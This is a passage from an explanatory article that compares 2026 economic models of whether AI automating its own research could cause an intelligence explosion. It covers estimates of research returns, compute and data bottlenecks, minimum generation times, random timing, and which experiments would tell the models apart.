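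| 0.4 | 0.8 | 7% longer than the last | 11.2 months | 7 years | 21 years |

At *λ* = 0.6, each doubling takes about 0.933 (2^(−0.1)) times as long as the one before. All future doublings together take 1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + … = 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15, times as long as the first, so infinitely many doublings would fit into seven and a half years. At *λ* = 0.4, the total time has no limit, and software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

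The two cases would be hard to tell apart in real data at first. The second doubling takes 5.6 months at *λ* = 0.6 and 6.4 months at *λ* = 0.4.

### What the infinity means

Nobody who works on these models seems to expect infinite progress. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down, since chips can run only so fast and researchers have to solve some problems one after another. They expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches physical and computational limits, but don't know how much progress would come first.

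Extrapolating such a curve can fail even when it fits the past well. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of the same kind to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade.

Toby Ord adds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. His example is the average time between a system's mistakes. If the system stops making mistakes at a certain kind of task, that time becomes infinite, but its accuracy has only risen to 100%. METR's time horizon is a similar measure. An infinite horizon would mean a model could do METR's kinds of task perfectly, but it might still be poor at other things.

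The practical question is how much faster progress would get, and for how long, before it reached a limit. Even if an explosion stopped after software efficiency had doubled ten times, software would be about a thousand times as efficient as when it began.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In 2025 Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill of METR did this for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. But the 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow down. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate that someone whose uncertainty matched the first interval would put the chance that *r*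 exceeds 1 at about 74%.

Epoch AI researchers and the research group Forethought, in work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, had also studied past software progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both found that this progress wouldn't accelerate by itself, so an intelligence explosion would need extra research effort from AI.

Chan and colleagues used the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, to estimate how fast an explosion might be. They assumed that AI had taken over all AI research and the first doubling of software efficiency took 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, and software would be roughly 360 times as efficient.

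The *λ* of 1.40 in this calculation is suspiciously high. Economists usually assume that *λ* is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Computing power also grew rapidly over the period that Ho and Whitfill studied, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this problem would make *r* look too high.

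The timing also depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*, which *r* doesn't measure. If both were half as large, *r* would still be 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

Research effort is hard to measure too. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each area, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped. If software efficiency triples in a year while the number of authors doubles, *r* comes out at about 1.6 (log 3/log 2). But if the true research effort quadrupled, *r* is only about 0.8 (log 3/log 4).

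Other errors could make the estimates too low. The estimates mostly cover the initial training of models and leave out gains from later training and better tools. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to more researchers, although a thousand mediocre researchers may not achieve what one brilliant researcher can. Economists have tested the model mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, so it may not work for an economy of millions of AI researchers.

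### Do experiments need more chips?

The estimates of *r* already account for ideas getting harder to find, because *β* measures that effect. The 17-month calculation leaves out the supply of computing power, which may be the most important of the other limits on progress.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to produce about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. In a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to a day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models, and OpenAI would presumably have to stop serving its customers to free up the chips.

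All these researchers would need to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went into experiments and 10% into the final training of its products. Running the AI researchers would also take up chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

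The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can replace another. The table shows how much it matters when a company multiplies its research labour by 1,000 without buying any chips, assuming that labour and computing start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | How well labour replaces computing | Research output rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Badly | 2 times |
| 1 | Moderately | 32 times |
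| 2 | Well | 266 times |

In the top row, even an unlimited number of researchers could never more than double the output.

In 2025 Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from data on AI companies, and two versions of their analysis gave opposite answers. Labour seems able to replace computing if useful experiments stay the same size, but not if they have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues conclude that in the second case better software alone couldn't cause an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

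Small experiments can already predict much about large models, so AI researchers might learn to get more from the chips they have. But some methods work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much bigger gains with a lot of computing power than with a little, so a researcher who tested it only on tiny models might have underestimated it.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028, internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, AI systems can partly make up for this by training on their own checked answers, but biology often requires slow real-world experiments.

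### The slowest steps

Any step that people still do can also hold back the rest. Pistillo and colleagues apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AI takes over a share *p* of the time a project needs and does that part *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI works 100 times as fast as people, an AI research project runs about 9 times as fast when AI does 90% of the work, 50 times as fast when it does 99%, and 100 times as fast when it does everything. Automating the last 1% therefore adds more speed than automating the first 90%, so automation could have modest effects for years and then greatly speed up research within a short time.

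Chan and colleagues cite a model of software and hardware progress by Davidson and others, in which automation spreads quickly enough to cause explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. Nobody yet has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

A similar problem arises if AI can improve only some parts of the software, as when AlphaEvolve sped up one operation in Gemini's training. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until an unimproved part holds it back. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

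### How short can a generation get?

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and even millions of AI researchers would have to wait for it to finish. Companies can partly avoid this wait by training an existing model further, and more efficient methods also shorten it.

Ord argues that this kind of delay determines whether progress could ever head towards infinity. He calls the time needed for one round of improvement the generation time. In an example from 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined that computers double in speed every two years and then take over the research that makes them faster. The next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, but only because the generation time shrinks towards zero.

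Suppose instead that each round doubles an AI's efficiency. The first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before, but never less than a month. The first four rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every round after that takes one month. Efficiency never becomes infinite, but at that pace it grows about 4,000-fold a year. Ord thinks a pattern like this is quite plausible, with progress speeding up until it reaches a much faster steady pace and then levelling off near some ceiling.

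The minimum time needed depends on the kind of improvement. An agent can rewrite its own tools in seconds, but Ord doubts that it could get far this way without changing the underlying model. Better training methods take months to pay off, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

Li and colleagues found a similar result when they added a fixed delay between discovering an improvement and using it. With a three-month delay and an *r* of about 1.39, efficiency always stays finite. In the long run, though, software that had reached a thousand times its starting efficiency would reach about a million times its starting efficiency some six months later. Growth in their model is even faster than in the example above because the expanding workforce achieves more in each round. A minimum generation time therefore rules out infinite progress but not an explosion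 that people would struggle to follow.

### Random timing

The 17-month calculation gives a single timetable because it assumes smooth progress. In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a model in which improvements arrive at random, and the average wait for the next one shrinks as the software gets better. The threshold is still *r* = 1, so chance affects only when an explosion happens.

With Chan and colleagues' values, and if each improvement doubles efficiency, progress becomes infinite after 19 months on average. The middle 90% of outcomes run from about 10 to 32 months. This range reflects only luck, because the calculation treats *r* as known. The wait could be much longer if *r* is only slightly above 1. Given the uncertainty about *r* described earlier, there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years even if *r* exceeds 1.

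The forecast doesn't become more precise, relative to the time left, as the explosion approaches. When the expected wait for the next doubling has fallen to one month, the expected time remaining is 4.2 months, with a 90% range from 2.1 to 7.1. A government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time would have to start while doublings still take at least 5.6 months. The calculation begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the government would have had to start before AI took over the research.

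Li and colleagues also calculate whether a company could prevent the explosion by giving some of its AI researchers other work, such as safety research. Permanently reassigning half of them would only delay the explosion, by a factor of about 2.6. To keep growth at a steady exponential rate, the company would have to reassign a larger share as the AI's abilities grew, reaching 47% when software was ten times as efficient as at the start and 85% when it was a thousand times as efficient.

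### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires that

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on AI ability > 1

They measure AI ability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests. Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1, meaning that doubling research inputs doubles software efficiency. Past data suggest that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the feedback to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, so each point must make research about 15% more productive.

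They roughly estimate that each point has made it about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. Doubling software efficiency would therefore raise research effort by only about half, too little to sustain the acceleration. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

This conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. The 9% relies on what engineers report about their own productivity, and METR considered similar reports from Anthropic's staff very weak evidence. Estimates of how fast software efficiency grows also range widely, and Cunningham and colleagues list one of 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of large models and another of 10-fold a year for the whole process. Using 2.5 instead of 3 in their formula raises the threshold from 15% to about 18%, while using 10 lowers it to about 7%, in which case 9% would already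 be enough.

Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably. If companies keep adding people and chips at the same rate as before, feedback as strong as Cunningham and colleagues estimate would eventually make software improve about 2.4 times as fast as it would without AI's help, and the pace would then level off. So METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast doesn't show that an explosion has begun.

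Revenue could strengthen the feedback, because better AI earns money that buys chips, which help produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the software loop, but it could restart progress that had stalled for lack of computing power.

An acceleration might also be limited to certain abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve AI software from the broader ones that matter to the economy. An AI could become superhuman at making training code faster while improving only slowly at work that a computer can't score. Ord notes that the usual model describes an explosion in efficiency, or in the amount of AI labour, and that there is still no model of an explosion in intelligence itself.

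### What would tell the models apart?

The four 2026 papers are mostly compatible, because they make different assumptions and answer different questions. They also use some terms differently. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of progress happening in months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for progress that becomes infinite in a finite time.

| Paper | Main assumption | Result | What would count against it |
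|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | AI does all the research, and chips and data don't hold it back | Progress ten times as fast after about 17 months | Adding AI researchers without adding chips hardly speeds up research |
| Ord | Each round of improvement takes some minimum time | Possibly very fast growth that never becomes infinite | Rounds keep getting shorter, with no sign of a minimum |
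| Li and colleagues | Improvements arrive at random, and faster as software gets better | The same threshold, with a wide range of dates | Improvements don't arrive any faster as software gets better |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Past relationships between effort, efficiency and ability still hold | Feedback not yet self-sustaining | Progress already accelerates at a company with fixed staff and chips |

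The most useful experiment would be for a company to give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of AI labour and computing and compare their progress. If teams with ten times the labour but the same computing did hardly any better, a software explosion would look much less likely. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both. Ord wants companies to report how long each generation of training takes.

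Watching for faster progress is less reliable, because whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the usual rating scale, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Observers would need to choose a measure in advance. A rising growth rate also doesn't show that an AI's ability will become infinite in a finite time. If ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would still be finite at every future date.

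Li and colleagues calculate how soon an ideal observer could tell an explosion from steady growth. This observer sees every improvement as it happens, knows exactly what kind of acceleration to look for and accepts a 5% chance of error either way. If each improvement raises efficiency by 5%, the observer needs about 45 improvements to tell, which leaves roughly seven months on average before their mathematical model reaches infinity. If each one doubles efficiency, the observer needs about eight, which leaves roughly two months. Real observers would probably take longer, since people outside the AI companies see only finished AI models and occasional reports.
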